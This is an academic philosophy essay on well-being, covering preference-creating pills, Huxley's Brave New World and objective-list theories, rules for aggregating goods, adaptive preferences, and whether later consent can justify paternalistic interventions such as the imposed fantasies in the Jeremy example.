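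People welcome many changes to what they want. Teachers give children new interests, and patients recovering from depression begin to care about things again. Somebody who thinks that creating a preference and satisfying it makes a person neither better nor worse off seems to have no reason to be pleased about these changes for the person's own sake.

Defenders of preference-affecting views reply that most of these changes help satisfy preferences the person already has or will have anyway. An interest in chess helps a child make friends and avoid boredom. A depressed patient usually wants to stop suffering. Defenders also argue that many new interests are discoveries. Whether a child would enjoy the cello depends partly on what her brain is like before she hears one, so the lessons may satisfy a disposition she already had. Yu's example of someone who has never tried Burmese food but would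 love it fits this description.

The appeal to dispositions is useful, but it has to limit which dispositions count. Arneson may already be disposed to love a life of reading if given the right chemical. If that disposition counts, the pill only reveals what he would enjoy. Defenders need to explain why a cello lesson reveals a preference someone already had while the pill creates a new one. They also have little to say about Hemmerich's Anna, whose only wish is to lie in bed, or about a newborn baby who dies. The baby had hardly any preferences about its future, so on these views it is hard to say how much it lost.

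Heathwood makes a related objection to the philosopher Dale Dorsey, who holds that a fact can't be a reason for doing something if it becomes a reason only because you do it. Dorsey's view resembles the necessitarian's refusal to count preferences that depend on the choice. His example is Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and has one more set of tests to take. She could instead swallow a pill that would make her want to remain a pilot just as strongly as she now wants to go into space. Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be imprudent, though he accepts that she would be just as well off.

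Heathwood replaces the pill with further thought. In his version, Faith has all the relevant information and prefers to become an astronaut, but if she thought longer, being a pilot would begin to appeal to her more. Dorsey's principle seems to imply that she should stop thinking and take the tests. Heathwood also describes Riesen, who has to paint his house white or gray and will be glad of whichever colour he picks. He prefers white now but would come to prefer gray if he kept thinking. The principle implies that he ought to choose white at once, but Heathwood thinks it doesn't matter what he does. He concludes that it is just as reasonable to change your desires to fit the world as to change the world to fit your desires.

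Heathwood is surely right about the paint, but a necessitarian can agree with him by appealing to Parfit's conditional desires. Riesen wants a white house only if he still likes white best when he has finished thinking, so choosing gray frustrates no desire. Faith may want to be an astronaut unless she thinks better of it, but she may not count a drug's effect as thinking better of it. Many serious attachments seem to be like this. People can accept that they may grow out of a friendship or a career without accepting every way of losing it. If so, Heathwood's cases show that some ways of losing a preference are harmless, but they don't settle whether the pill is.

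### Desires that the story leaves out

Yu defends an ordinary preference theory against Dorsey's case without being neutral about new preferences. He argues that the description of Faith omits several desires that readers naturally assume she has. She probably wants to keep the desires central to who she is, to avoid artificial changes to her psychology, and to live a meaningful life. Yu compares her to a lifelong Boston Red Sox fan who wants the team to win and also wants to keep caring whether it wins. He also points out that people who would happily learn to love classical music from their friends would be uneasy if the love came from a drug.

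These hidden desires can determine whether someone should take the pill. Yu supposes that Faith has a desire of strength 5 to be an astronaut and a hidden desire of strength 3 to keep that ambition. If she becomes an astronaut, she satisfies both and scores 5 + 3 = 8. If she takes the pill, she satisfies a new desire of strength 5 to be a pilot but frustrates the hidden one, and scores 5 − 3 = 2. So even a theorist who counts new preferences in full should advise her to refuse the pill.

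A more sophisticated pill could also give Faith a counter-desire to have lost her old ambition. If this counter-desire has a strength of 3, the pill scores 5 − 3 + 3 = 5, which is still less than 8. At a strength of 6, the pill scores 5 − 3 + 6 = 8, and the two options tie. Yu accepts this result, which he considers only slightly unwelcome. He suggests that self-respect might still give Faith a reason to take her existing commitments seriously, even if self-interest doesn't favour either option.

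Yu also accepts that someone without hidden desires should be indifferent. He imagines a small child who wants chocolate ice cream. She could get it, or she could swap her desire for an equally strong desire for vanilla and get vanilla. Nothing seems to be at stake for her. If we insist that Faith is no more attached to her ambition than the child is to chocolate, he thinks we should say that Faith should be indifferent too.

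This is a good explanation of why the pill repels most people, and it requires no new way of counting. Whether it makes Arneson better off refusing depends on the numbers. Let *h* be the strength of his hidden desires to remain who he is. Refusing now scores 60 + *h*, and the pill scores 140 − *h*, so he is better off refusing if *h* is greater than 40. If *h* is 50, refusing scores 110 and the pill scores 90. But if a chemist raised the strength of the new attachments from 200 to 250, the pill would score 140. The original case also stipulates that the gain outweighs every loss, including the frustration of any hidden desires. Yu's reply therefore succeeds only against pills of moderate strength, and people who reject the pill at any strength need a different argument.

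Some of them may think that Arneson's two lives are too different to compare. This would undermine the claim that the pill makes him better off, but also the claim that it makes him worse off. As Arneson noted, we should then be neither glad nor sad for a friend who accidentally swallowed such a pill.

### Whether Arneson survives

A simpler reply is that the contented reader is not Arneson. Arneson's loves and values are a large part of who he is, and the pill replaces all of them at once. If the result is a new person with Arneson's memories, the pill does not benefit Arneson, because it gets rid of him and gives somebody else a very good life. Both hedonists and preference theorists can give this reply, which resembles the worry that wiping a man's memory for the experience machine might end his life.

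The reply is more plausible if survival comes in degrees. Suppose Arneson should count his later gains only in proportion to how much of him remains, and let *k* be that proportion. The pill is then worth 200*k* − 60 to him and refusing is worth 60, so he should take it only if *k* is greater than 0.6. A theorist who thinks Arneson survives completely could get the same threshold by discounting the preferences the pill creates. Both approaches make replacing someone's attachments harder to justify, though a large enough gain can still justify it.

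But the pill could replace only Arneson's love for Sam and leave his memories, intelligence, sense of humour and most of his tastes alone. People fall in and out of love without becoming someone else, so *k* might be 0.95. If the pill removed a love with a strength of 60 and created one with a strength of 200, it would be worth 0.95 × 200 − 60 = +130. Many people would still object to losing the most important thing in their lives, and identity explains very little of that objection.

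Gradual change creates another difficulty. Suppose Arneson takes a weaker pill every week, and each one leaves 99% of him intact. After a hundred weeks, only about 37% of him remains (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). No single pill threatens his survival if he compares himself with the man he was a week earlier, but he is well below the 60% threshold if he compares himself with the man who took the first pill. However, an ordinary person may change as much between the ages of 20 and 60, and hardly anyone would say that the 20-year-old has died.

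## Contented citizens in Brave New World and the objective-list theories

In Arneson's example, the pill takes away someone's husband, friends and career. The citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) have no such attachments to lose, because the state conditions them before they have loved anything.

In Brave New World, workers at a London hatchery grow embryos in bottles and sort them into castes, from Alphas down to Epsilons. They give the lower castes less oxygen, which stunts first the brain and then the skeleton. Embryos bound for the tropics pass through cool tunnels where hard X-rays cause them discomfort, so they grow up with a horror of cold. Future rocket engineers get twice as much nourishment when they are upside down, and are only truly happy standing on their heads. The hatchery's director says in the first chapter that the purpose of all this conditioning is to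 make people like a destiny they can't escape. As adults, the lower castes do seven and a half hours of easy work a day, followed by games, sex and "feelies", which are films the audience can feel. If anything still upsets them, they take a drug called soma.

A few citizens are miserable anyway, and the state sends misfits to islands. The rest raise a harder question. According to Mustapha Mond, the Controller of Western Europe, they get what they want and never want what they can't get.

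Objections that rest on existing preferences have little force here. A presentist counts only the preferences that exist now, and an embryo has none. A necessitarian counts only those that would exist whatever the hatchery did, and nearly everything an Epsilon later wants depends on what it did to him. An antifrustrationist, who wants only to avoid frustrated preferences, should find the society Mond describes close to ideal. Even Yu's hidden desire to remain who one is would count in the state's favour, since a contented Epsilon presumably wants to stay an Epsilon. A hedonist could object that a different upbringing would have made the Epsilon happier, but Mond claims that the lower castes are happier than the Alphas.

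### Mond and the Savage

Mond defends this society in a long argument with John, known as the Savage. John grew up on a reservation outside it and learned from Shakespeare how to talk about life.

The Savage complains that *Othello* is better than the feelies, and Mond agrees. He says that tragedy needs social instability, and that his society gave up great art and most of science in return for happiness. Mond himself was a gifted physicist who gave up research to become a Controller. But he concedes only that *Othello* is the better work. One play can be better than another without being better *for* the people who watch it, and Mond never says that his citizens would live better lives if they saw *Othello*.

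The Savage then says that a man who spends his days on soft chairs and easy pleasures has been degraded. Mond asks what he has been degraded from, and replies that the man is perfect by this society's standards and can be called degraded only by some other standard. The Savage answers, quoting *Troilus and Cressida*, that value doesn't depend on one person's will, and that a thing must be precious in itself as well as to whoever prizes it. Mond protests that this is going rather far, but gives no argument against it.

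Mond then says that soma gives people in a few minutes the patience that once took years of moral training, and that a monthly dose of adrenaline gives them the benefits of fear and rage without the inconveniences. The Savage says he likes the inconveniences and wants poetry, danger, freedom and goodness. Mond tells him that he is claiming the right to be unhappy. Mond adds the right to grow old, go hungry, catch typhoid and suffer unspeakable pain, and after a long silence the Savage claims them all.

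The Savage shouldn't have accepted Mond's claim that a society must take both poetry and typhoid or neither. Poetry doesn't require typhoid, and Mond offers only his own word that the two go together. In a later foreword, Huxley wrote that the story's most serious defect was giving the Savage only two alternatives, an insane life in utopia and a hardly less strange one in the village.

A right to be unhappy also wouldn't show that the citizens live badly. That right concerns what others may do to the Savage, and he could insist on it even if Mond were correct about welfare. To criticise the citizens' lives, he needs his other claim, that some things are precious in themselves.

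### What the list says they lack

Objective-list theorists make that claim. *The Elements of Well-Being*, an article in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, describes a typical list of pleasure, knowledge of important matters, friendship, significant achievement and autonomy. Mond's citizens have pleasure but very little of the rest. The state locks away old books and teaches a science that Mond compares to a cookery book nobody may question. It takes great care to stop people loving anyone too much. The lower castes do childishly simple work, and their conditioning, in Mond's phrase, lays down rails that they have to run along.

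One argument for counting these things compares lives with the same amount of pleasure, as Crisp and Lin did for contact with reality. Two women might enjoy their evenings equally, one with old friends who know her well and the other with cheerful acquaintances who would hardly notice if somebody else took her place. If the first woman is better off, even assuming that neither ever needs help, then friendship adds something besides enjoyment. Another argument appeals to what people want for those they love. Parents who had to choose an Alpha or an Epsilon bottle for their child would probably choose the Alpha, even if they believed that Epsilons were happier. A hedonist can reply that such parents don't really believe this or are thinking of status, which may well be true of some of them.

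The best-known argument is against preference theories. John Rawls imagined a man who wants to spend his life counting the blades of grass in different lawns. Parfit added that the man knows he could achieve great things in applied mathematics but still prefers to count. A theory based on people's informed preferences about their own lives implies that counting could be better for him. Parfit also imagined a man whose greatest wish is to cause as much pain as he can without anyone finding out. The same theory implies that a life of undetected cruelty could be best for him.

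Preference theorists sometimes reply that real people who knew the facts would never want such things. Parfit thinks this reply is inadequate, because anyone who admits that the imagined man's preference would be bad for him has already given up the view that welfare consists in getting what one wants, even if the two rarely differ in practice. He points out that Henry Sidgwick, whom people often cite for the informed-preference view, considered and rejected it. Sidgwick held instead that a person's good is what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason.

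The grass-counter example is less decisive than it seems. Parfit specifies that the mathematics would be especially useful, so some of our disappointment may be on behalf of the people it would have helped. If nobody would ever read the man's theorems, and he loved counting grass but found mathematics boring, it would be much less obvious that he had chosen badly for himself. Parfit says that such cases may have less force against preference-hedonism, because it is fairly plausible that whatever people want to experience is good for them while they experience it. A hedonist can therefore accept that counting grass is good for the man and that the feelies are good for the Epsilons.

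List theorists also have to explain why their list includes these goods and not others, and how much each one counts, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *AI Wellbeing*. Preference theorists have a simple answer to both questions, since they hold that anything a person wants is good for them and counts according to how much they want it. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, defends a list meant to keep what attracts people to preference theory and to answer the charge that such lists are arbitrary.

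Another answer is perfectionism, which derives the list from a single principle. A creature lives well by developing the capacities that make it the kind of creature it is, so a good life for a cat differs from a good life for a human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes Aristotelian theories like this one as a version of the objective list. Perfectionists can object that the hatchery starves human embryos of oxygen so that they can't develop human capacities. But this objection depends on the Epsilons still being human in the relevant sense. The hatchery's scientists hope to breed workers who mature as fast as cows. If they went far enough, they might produce a new kind of creature whose nature really was to operate a lift and enjoy the feelies, and a perfectionist would have to say that it was flourishing.

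### Adding up the goods

Most objective lists include pleasure, so accepting one doesn't settle whether the citizens live badly. Suppose a citizen's life scores 20 for pleasure and nothing for friendship or knowledge, while an ordinary life scores 9 for pleasure, 5 for friendship and 5 for knowledge. If we add the scores, the citizen's life is better, by 20 to 19. Giving friendship and knowledge more weight could reverse the result, but Mond could then reverse it again by increasing the dose of soma. An objection that holds at any dose needs a rule for combining the goods other than adding their scores.

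The table compares three rules with simple addition. It includes a third life, in which Mond raises pleasure to 30 and allows a little friendship and knowledge, scored at 3 each.

| Rule | Soma only (20, 0, 0) | Ordinary life (9, 5, 5) | Soma with concessions (30, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 20 | 19 | 36 |
| Add, but count no more than 12 for pleasure | 12 | 19 | 18 |
| Require at least 3 of each good, then add | Not a good life | 19 | 36 |
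| Multiply the scores | 0 | 225 | 270 |

The case for a *cap* is that more pleasure seems to matter less when someone already has plenty. But diminishing returns alone would not limit how much pleasure can add. If each unit of pleasure above 10 counted for half, the soma life would fall to 15, but Mond could bring it back to 20 by raising pleasure to 30. Pleasure must add nothing beyond some level, or its total contribution must at least approach a limit that it never reaches. This idea gets some support from Parfit, who refused to believe that any number of barely good days could outweigh fifty superb years.

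Heathwood argues against that refusal by comparing the fifty superb years with a life twice as long in which each year is 95% as good. The longer life seems better. The same change can be made again and again, and each time it seems like an improvement. After ninety doublings, each year is only about 1% as good as at the start, yet the last life should be better than the first. This is a serious problem for anyone who caps the pleasure that can count over a whole life, because they have to say that one of the steps was not an improvement. A cap on how much can count at any one time avoids the problem, because the later lives contain less pleasure per year. But that kind of cap has the awkward implication that somebody with good friends, wide knowledge and 12 units of pleasure would gain nothing by rising to 20.

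Requiring a *minimum* of each good treats welfare like a diet, in which extra bread can't make up for a complete lack of vitamin C. This fits the common thought that no amount of fun could fully compensate for a life without friendship. However, a minimum of knowledge or achievement would imply that infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities can't have good lives, which is hard to accept about a happy child. Mond could also meet the requirement easily, by supplying 3 units of friendship and knowledge, and then go back to increasing the soma.

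*Multiplying* the scores is one way to make goods count only in combination. The soma-only life then scores nothing, since anything times zero is zero. The rationale is that the goods improve one another, as when knowing a friend well makes her company better. But once every score is above zero, a large enough gain in pleasure can still make up for a shortage of the other goods, so the life with concessions scores higher than the ordinary one. Of these rules, only the cap still ranks the ordinary life higher, and only narrowly. If Mond raised friendship and knowledge to 4 each, his citizens would beat the ordinary life under the cap by 20 to 19. But they would then have nearly as much friendship and knowledge as anybody else, and it is no longer clear that we should object.

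### Goods that leave a person cold

Peter Railton made the main objection to list theories in 1986. He thought that what is good for a person must have some connection with what they would find compelling or attractive, at least if they were rational and aware. Denying this, he wrote, would give us "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". If we gave an Epsilon a ticket to *Othello*, he would be bored and confused, and it seems wrong to insist that the evening did him good.

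Many philosophers have taken Railton's thought to mean that nothing is good for a person unless they value it. Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, thinks this is too strong. Babies and dogs don't value anything in the required sense, but happiness is surely good for them. He also imagines somebody who spends a whole life eating, dancing and playing with great enjoyment but doesn't value enjoyment. He thinks this life must be better than one spent staring at a wall.

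He proposes that something is good for a person only if having it involves some positive feeling. In his example, Ann's job, family and religion fail this condition because her job is tedious, her family is toxic and her religion only shames her. A theory on which these things were good for her anyway would be alienating in Railton's sense. But a man's friendships can still count as good for him if they have brought him a great deal of joy and affection, even if he doesn't value friendship.

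On either version of the requirement, we could not improve the Epsilon's life now by giving him the goods he lacks, such as *Othello*, but the hatchery may still have harmed him. If the workers had given the embryo enough oxygen and he had grown up among books, he might have loved the play, which would then have met Railton's condition. So a list theorist can accept the condition and still think that the Epsilon has a worse life than he could have had.

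### Enjoying what is worth enjoying

Railton's objection makes it attractive to say that something is good for a person only if it is worthwhile and the person enjoys or wants it. Philosophers call this a hybrid theory, and Parfit suggested an early version at the end of his appendix. Heathwood names Robert Adams, Fred Feldman, Shelly Kagan and William Lauinger among those who have since developed the idea. The Savage's line from Shakespeare also seems to mean that both conditions are needed.

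Hedonists ask whether knowledge or the awareness of beauty would be good for someone who didn't enjoy it and did not want it to continue at all. The answer seems to be no, and they conclude that all the value was in the enjoyment. Parfit objects that this assumes the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Even if knowledge has no value without enjoyment, enjoyment may have less value without knowledge. Parfit suggests that the two might have little value separately but a great deal together.

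On the hybrid theory, welfare requires enjoying something worthwhile. Soma clearly fails this requirement because it produces enjoyment with no worthwhile object. The theory's implications are less clear for the rest of the citizens' lives, which include games, sex, music and company. These are worthwhile on many objective lists, and calling them worthless because the lower castes enjoy them is probably snobbery.

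How much a hybrid theory can object to depends on how much value it gives to pleasure in worthless things. On a strict version, that pleasure has no value. The soma-taker then gains nothing however happy he feels, but it is also hard to explain why a baby's delight at a rattle is good for the baby. A milder version gives all pleasure some value and gives pleasure in worthwhile things more. Suppose pleasure in worthwhile things counts three times as much. If all 9 units of pleasure in the ordinary life are of that kind, they are worth 27, which is more than the citizen's 20. But Mond can reverse the result by raising the dose until the citizen has more than 27 units.

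Heathwood also doubts that hybrid theories fully satisfy the intuition behind Railton's objection. One reason to share his doubt is that the strict version can be alienating too. It implies that if a grass-counter has loved every day of his life, none of it was good for him, because he loved the wrong thing.

### Wants that shrink to fit

Philosophers have described something like the hatchery's conditioning in ordinary life. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's taste changes without his noticing, because he can't have what he wanted. Elster calls such preferences *adaptive*. He asked why anyone should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants when they may have come to want only what it offers.

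Amartya Sen applied the point to poverty. Beggars, landless labourers and wives controlled by their husbands may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, because it would be unbearable to keep grieving over what they lack. If we measured their welfare by their satisfaction, we would underestimate how badly off they are. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes women in India who accepted lower wages than men for heavy work as the way things were.

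Unlike the fox and Sen's labourers, Huxley's Epsilons have never wanted anything other than what they have. The fox wanted the grapes at first and might want them again if he could reach them, and Sen's labourers would mostly be glad of more food. Giving an Epsilon more options doesn't help him. According to Mond, the state once tried a four-hour working day in Ireland, and the only results were unrest and greater use of soma. Mond is biased, but it is plausible that people bred for work would not know what to do with free time.

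It is also hard to say what makes an adaptive preference suspect. Everyone's tastes depend on their upbringing and what was available, and people who come to terms with an injury or a lost ambition often seem wise. One test is whether a person would keep the preference after learning how they acquired it. Many of the people in Sen's examples might fail that test, but a well-conditioned Epsilon would pass it, if he could understand the explanation. The alternative is to say that adapting is bad when it reconciles people to the lack of something valuable. That fits the intuition that the Epsilon's preferences are suspect, but it relies on a list of what is valuable, so adaptive preferences can't be independent evidence that the list is correct.

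Critics call objective-list theories paternalistic because they let a comfortable philosopher tell contented people that their lives are going badly, and perhaps go on to make them live differently. Defenders reply in part that a judgement about somebody's welfare gives nobody permission to interfere. Nussbaum adds that her list is of *capabilities*, which are things people should be able to do, whether or not they do them. A person with enough food can still choose to fast. Sen declined to draw up a single fixed list and preferred to leave it to public discussion. A further reply applies to the World State, where the Controllers have already decided what everyone will want, so deferring to the citizens' wants means deferring to the Controllers.

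These replies work better for Nussbaum's labourers than for adult Epsilons. Opening the library gives an Epsilon no new capability if he can't understand the books. Giving him an Alpha's mind and tastes, if that were possible, would replace everything he now cares about, and he might object to that as strongly as Arneson objected to his pill. A list theorist can therefore consistently oppose both making more Epsilons and interfering with the existing ones.

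### Having the pleasure and the rest

Mond insists that people have to choose between happiness and everything else. Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a future in which they wouldn't have to. Its technology is so advanced that machines do all the necessary work and people can control their own mental states. The first thing Bostrom thinks these people could have is great pleasure, which he takes seriously as a good. They could also take that pleasure in understanding important truths or appreciating beauty. They could be active instead of passive, set themselves difficult goals, and keep up relationships and traditions that matter to them.

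In the terms used above, Bostrom's people might score 20 for pleasure, 5 for friendship and 5 for knowledge. Their total of 30 is higher than that of Mond's citizen or the ordinary life, and they score at least as high as either on every good. They rank first under every rule in the table. A hedonist would consider them as well off as the citizens on soma, and so would have no reason to oppose adding the other goods if the pleasure stays the same.

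Achievement is harder to supply. The Savage complains that people in the World State sacrifice too little for what they have, and in Bostrom's future a machine could do better than any person at nearly everything. Bostrom answers that people could adopt artificial purposes, as they do in games. A mountaineer who climbs on foot when she could take a helicopter still achieves something. It is less certain that artificial purposes could replace work that other people need. A doctor who cured patients only because the work had been reserved for humans might feel that she was playing a game.

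The woman in the opening scene may already be close to the life that Bostrom describes. If she still sees her friends, learns things and works hard at something while enjoying her daily bliss, she has little reason to regret the treatment on an objective-list theory. She has a strong reason to regret it if the bliss absorbs her so much that she gradually stops doing those things.

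## Pleasure given without asking and welcomed afterwards

The woman in the opening scene accepted an offer. Fehige and Wessels, who invented the example of the purple tree in Sydney, also describe a man called Jeremy who doesn't ask before he acts. While you sleep, he replaces your life with pleasant fantasies of a kind you have always declined.

Suppose Jeremy interrupts the fantasies after a year and tells you everything. You might be appalled and still refuse them, or you might thank him and ask to go back. A hedonist sees little difference between the two cases, because the year was equally pleasant in both. Jeremy seems to have wronged you if you are appalled, and it isn't obvious that thanking him would change that.

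### Better off and still wronged

People who say that Jeremy wronged you are usually appealing to a constraint, a rule about how people may treat one another. Constraints imply nothing about how well anyone's life goes, so someone who thinks Jeremy broke one can agree with the hedonist that you had a wonderful year and are better off for it.

People are often both wronged and left better off by the same act. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, imagines a prankster who throws your bag into a river. Neither of you knew that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into it. You can be glad that he did it and still ask him to pay for your ruined belongings. In a similar case, hoodlums knock you out and you miss a plane that later explodes.

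The benefits in these examples are accidental, whereas Jeremy meant to do you good. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, discusses a real case closer to his. In a 2013 video, a woman named Jessica stands at the edge of a cliff, attached to a rope, and repeatedly tells her boyfriend not to push her. He pushes her anyway. She later said that she was glad he had, and that earlier in the day she had told him, "If I can't jump, you need to push me." Sun argues that he still wronged her, because her refusal at the edge withdrew her earlier permission. Anyone who thinks the boyfriend did nothing wrong will probably point to that earlier permission, but Jeremy had no such permission.

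### Refusal, manipulation and deception

Jeremy may have broken several constraints at once. Small changes to the story separate them.

In the original story, he *overrides a refusal*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that a single patient can veto a treatment even when many expert doctors favour it, and lists seven main arguments for this power. Three, based on protection, trust and the prevention of abuse, are largely about what would go wrong without it. The other four, based on autonomy, self-ownership, non-domination and personal integrity, seem to apply even when a doctor is certain to help.

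Sun adds her own view that the power to consent also protects bodily integrity, by which she means people's experience of the body as the point where their inner life meets the rest of the world. This fits Jeremy's case unusually well, because he takes over exactly that point.

In a second version, Jeremy puts a drug in your evening tea that makes you want the fantasies. When he asks you in the morning, you say yes. You are no longer refusing when the fantasies begin, so the complaint is now that he *manipulated* you. Chwang argues that brainwashing is wrong because it causes consent by skipping the person's rational processes. The constraint against manipulation therefore rests on the idea that people should govern their lives by their own judgement. This constraint is hard to state precisely, because parents also give children values without asking them. Chwang admits that he has no account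 of which causes of consent are legitimate.

In a third version, Jeremy tells you that his device will help you sleep, and you agree to use it. He has *deceived* you, so you agreed to something other than what you got. The classic example of such deception is Kant's borrower, who gets a loan by promising to repay it when he knows he won't. Many Kant scholars have used this example to argue that treating someone merely as a means is treating them in a way they haven't agreed to, or couldn't agree to. Fahmy, in *Never Merely as a Means*, thinks such accounts give the wrong answers in simple cases, because they generalise from a duty that happens to depend on consent. But the duty not to deceive people about a treatment does seem to depend on consent. If a patient asks her doctor not to tell her whether she is getting the drug or a placebo, she has no grounds for complaint when he doesn't.

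### Carter's appeal to consent

If Jeremy wronged you by acting without your consent, perhaps you can give it afterwards. In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism roughly as interfering with people's liberty for their own good. He suggests that parents who do this to a child are wagering that the child will later see the wisdom of it.

Rosemary Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, turned this suggestion into a general theory. She held that people have a right not to suffer coercive interference, but can waive it by consenting. According to Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, Carter accepts explicit consent given either before or after the interference. She also accepts a disposition to consent afterwards if asked or given a relevant piece of information. In her earlier thesis, *A justification of paternalism*, Carter (1974) argued that this kind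 of consent is necessary to justify paternalism. She thought it was also sufficient, unless it was obtained by "warping" the person's preferences or given through ignorance or a logical error.

Under Carter's theory, Jeremy acted wrongly in the first ending, because you know everything and still refuse. The second ending is harder to judge. Suppose you had always declined the fantasies because you expected them to be dull, but then found them enthralling. If you now agree to what he did, judging by standards you held all along, he appears to meet Carter's condition.

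Van De Veer found it mysterious that consent on Tuesday could waive a right that someone violated on Monday. He also objected that whether an act was permissible would depend on luck. If lightning killed you before you could agree, Jeremy would have acted wrongly, although the same act would have been permissible if you had lived and agreed.

Chwang replies that consent given in advance has the same problem. A malicious colleague might trick a surgeon into believing that a patient had agreed to an operation. If permissibility depends on the facts, the surgeon has also acted wrongly through bad luck. If it depends on reasonable expectations, neither the surgeon nor someone who reasonably expects later consent has acted wrongly. Chwang also sees nothing mysterious in later consent justifying an earlier act, since a bank can be justified in lending money today because the borrower will repay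 it next year.

This reply shows that later consent is a coherent idea, but it doesn't help Jeremy much. Chwang distinguishes consent from gratitude. You can consent to eat at a friend's favourite restaurant while wishing you were at your own, and you can be grateful for things you never consented to, such as the loss of the bag with the scorpion in it. He takes consent to mean not minding what someone does, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation. Your thanks in the second ending are therefore not yet consent, because you could love the fantasies and still want Jeremy to answer for what he did.

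Giving up your claim may not make what Jeremy did permissible. Chwang tentatively suggests that later consent might be a kind of forgiveness. People normally forgive wrongs, so forgiving Jeremy would seem to concede that he committed one.

Jeremy could also have asked you. The standard example in favour of later consent comes from John Stuart Mill, who imagined an officer seizing a man about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. The officer doesn't know of any refusal, and the man presumably doesn't want to fall in the river. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* holds that stopping him is justified even if he condemns it afterwards, provided that nobody knew at the time that he wouldn't consent. Jeremy knew that you wouldn't consent, and he had time at breakfast to tell you if he thought you were wrong about how dull the fantasies would be.

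Chwang also concedes a point that counts against Jeremy. He accepts that it is wrong to force sex on someone who refuses, however confident the aggressor is that the victim will consent later. He explains that in such intimate matters, a refusal outweighs consent given at another time. Taking over everything a person sees and feels for a year is surely intimate enough for the same rule to apply.

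Pope (2005), in *Monstrous Impersonation*, suspects that even the few coherent consent-based defences of overriding people's voluntary choices ultimately rely on the benefit to those people. He would rather weigh that benefit openly against the loss of liberty. He seems partly right, because your gratitude seems to excuse Jeremy partly by suggesting that he did you good. But weighing the two openly would not protect you from Jeremy, since he could always increase the benefit by making the fantasies more pleasant.

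### Consent that the intervention produced

Suppose you are grateful because the fantasies changed what you care about. Carter's clause about warping excludes this kind of consent, and most people who discuss the question agree with her. If such consent counted, anyone who could reliably produce it would be free to do anything.

Chwang points out that brainwashing you into agreeing beforehand would be no better than brainwashing you into approving afterwards, so the timing of the consent is not the problem. When brainwashing has changed someone's mind, he thinks their earlier opinion counts for more than their later one. But this doesn't cover a child raised in a cult, who had no earlier opinion. The possibility of brainwashing also makes Jeremy's confidence look suspicious, because he can be nearly certain that you will thank him if he controls whether you do.

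Later gladness can be a poor guide even when nobody has tampered with it. Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes a drug that leads its user to make terrible choices and be happy with them. This gladness is easy to dismiss because it is unreasonable. In her harder case, parents are deciding whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. If they decide against it, he will grow up with friends, interests and a character shaped by his deafness. They will love him as he is and be glad they didn't change him. Their gladness will be reasonable and based on an accurate view of his life, yet it doesn't seem to show that they should refuse the implant.

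You might be grateful to Jeremy for a similar reason. After a year, the fantasies contain places you know well and projects you have worked hard on, and it would be natural to want to keep them. That would explain your gratitude without showing that he was right to start.

Even approval that the intervention itself produced may still affect what other people should do. Sun reports a variation by Tom Dougherty on the story of Odysseus, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that the Sirens' song can't lure him to his death. The song of Dougherty's "Subtle Sirens" leaves Odysseus sane but permanently changes what he wants, and he calmly orders his crew to untie him so that he can spend his life listening. Dougherty thinks the crew would be wrong to keep him tied up, because they would be holding a rational man against his will. If he is right, it would be wrong to drag you out of the fantasies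 once you calmly want to stay, even though Jeremy had no right to put you there.

### If Jeremy had asked first

Suppose Jeremy had described the fantasies accurately, let you sample them and waited for an answer, and you had said yes. Most of the complaints above would no longer apply. He would not have overridden a refusal or deceived you. If the fantasies later changed your values, you would have known about that when you agreed. Anyone who still objects when there is prior approval like this must usually object to the outcome, perhaps because your new life lacks things on the objective list.

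Sun's argument leaves one exception. She believes consent to what others do to your body is valid only if you can take it back. Dougherty imagines a patient who agrees to surgery without anaesthetic and, halfway through, begs the surgeon to stop. He thinks it's plausible that the surgeon may carry on, because pain and fear have disturbed the patient's judgement. Sun thinks carrying on would be a violation. She wants a high standard for giving consent and a low one for withdrawing it, since acting on someone's body without consent wrongs them, but failing to act on their consent generally doesn't.

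On her view, Jeremy would have to give you a way out and let you use it. The implications are less clear if the fantasies guarantee that you will never want to leave, because Jeremy would then have no withdrawal of consent to ignore. But Sun also holds that people lack the authority to deny their future selves the ability to protect their bodily integrity, and a treatment that removed any wish to protect it might have the same effect. Her argument therefore casts some doubt even on an informed choice to enter the fantasies for life.

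### Whom the constraint protects

If the fantasies are better for you, a constraint that stops Jeremy from supplying them deprives you of a benefit, and it is hard to see whom it protects. Critics of constraints also point out that a rule about what Jeremy may do gives nobody else a reason to step in. Suppose an electrical fault switches on his device in your bedroom. Nobody has overridden your refusal, so the constraint does not apply. If we think a friend should switch the device off for your sake, it seems we must think the fantasies are bad for you after all.

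The usual reply is that people have authority over their own lives, including the authority to make them go worse. Suppose a neighbour secretly answers your letters and writes better replies than you would have. The replies might not harm you, but it was up to you to answer the letters. The constraint against giving pleasure without asking likewise protects your authority to decide what happens to you, which you can lose without becoming worse off.

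This reply also covers the electrical fault. Your friend knows that you don't want to live in a fantasy. Whether or not she thinks your decision was good for you, she can switch off the device out of respect for it, just as she might stop a hospital from giving you a treatment you had declined.

The reply is weaker if you had never heard of such fantasies and so had made no decision about them. It also can't explain why somebody might regret the outcome itself. If everyone Jeremy treated were now content and wanted to stay, their authority over their lives would be a reason to leave them alone. Someone who finds that outcome sad, and doesn't just object to how it was brought about, needs an objective-list theory or a preference-affecting view to explain why.

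### Drugging one person to protect five

Constraints face a well-known puzzle. Suppose somebody is about to drug five people into permanent bliss against their will. You can stop him only by doing the same to a sixth person, Ann, who also refuses. Most defenders of constraints say you may not drug Ann. But if drugging people against their will is so bad, it seems odd to forbid the one act that would make it happen to fewer people.

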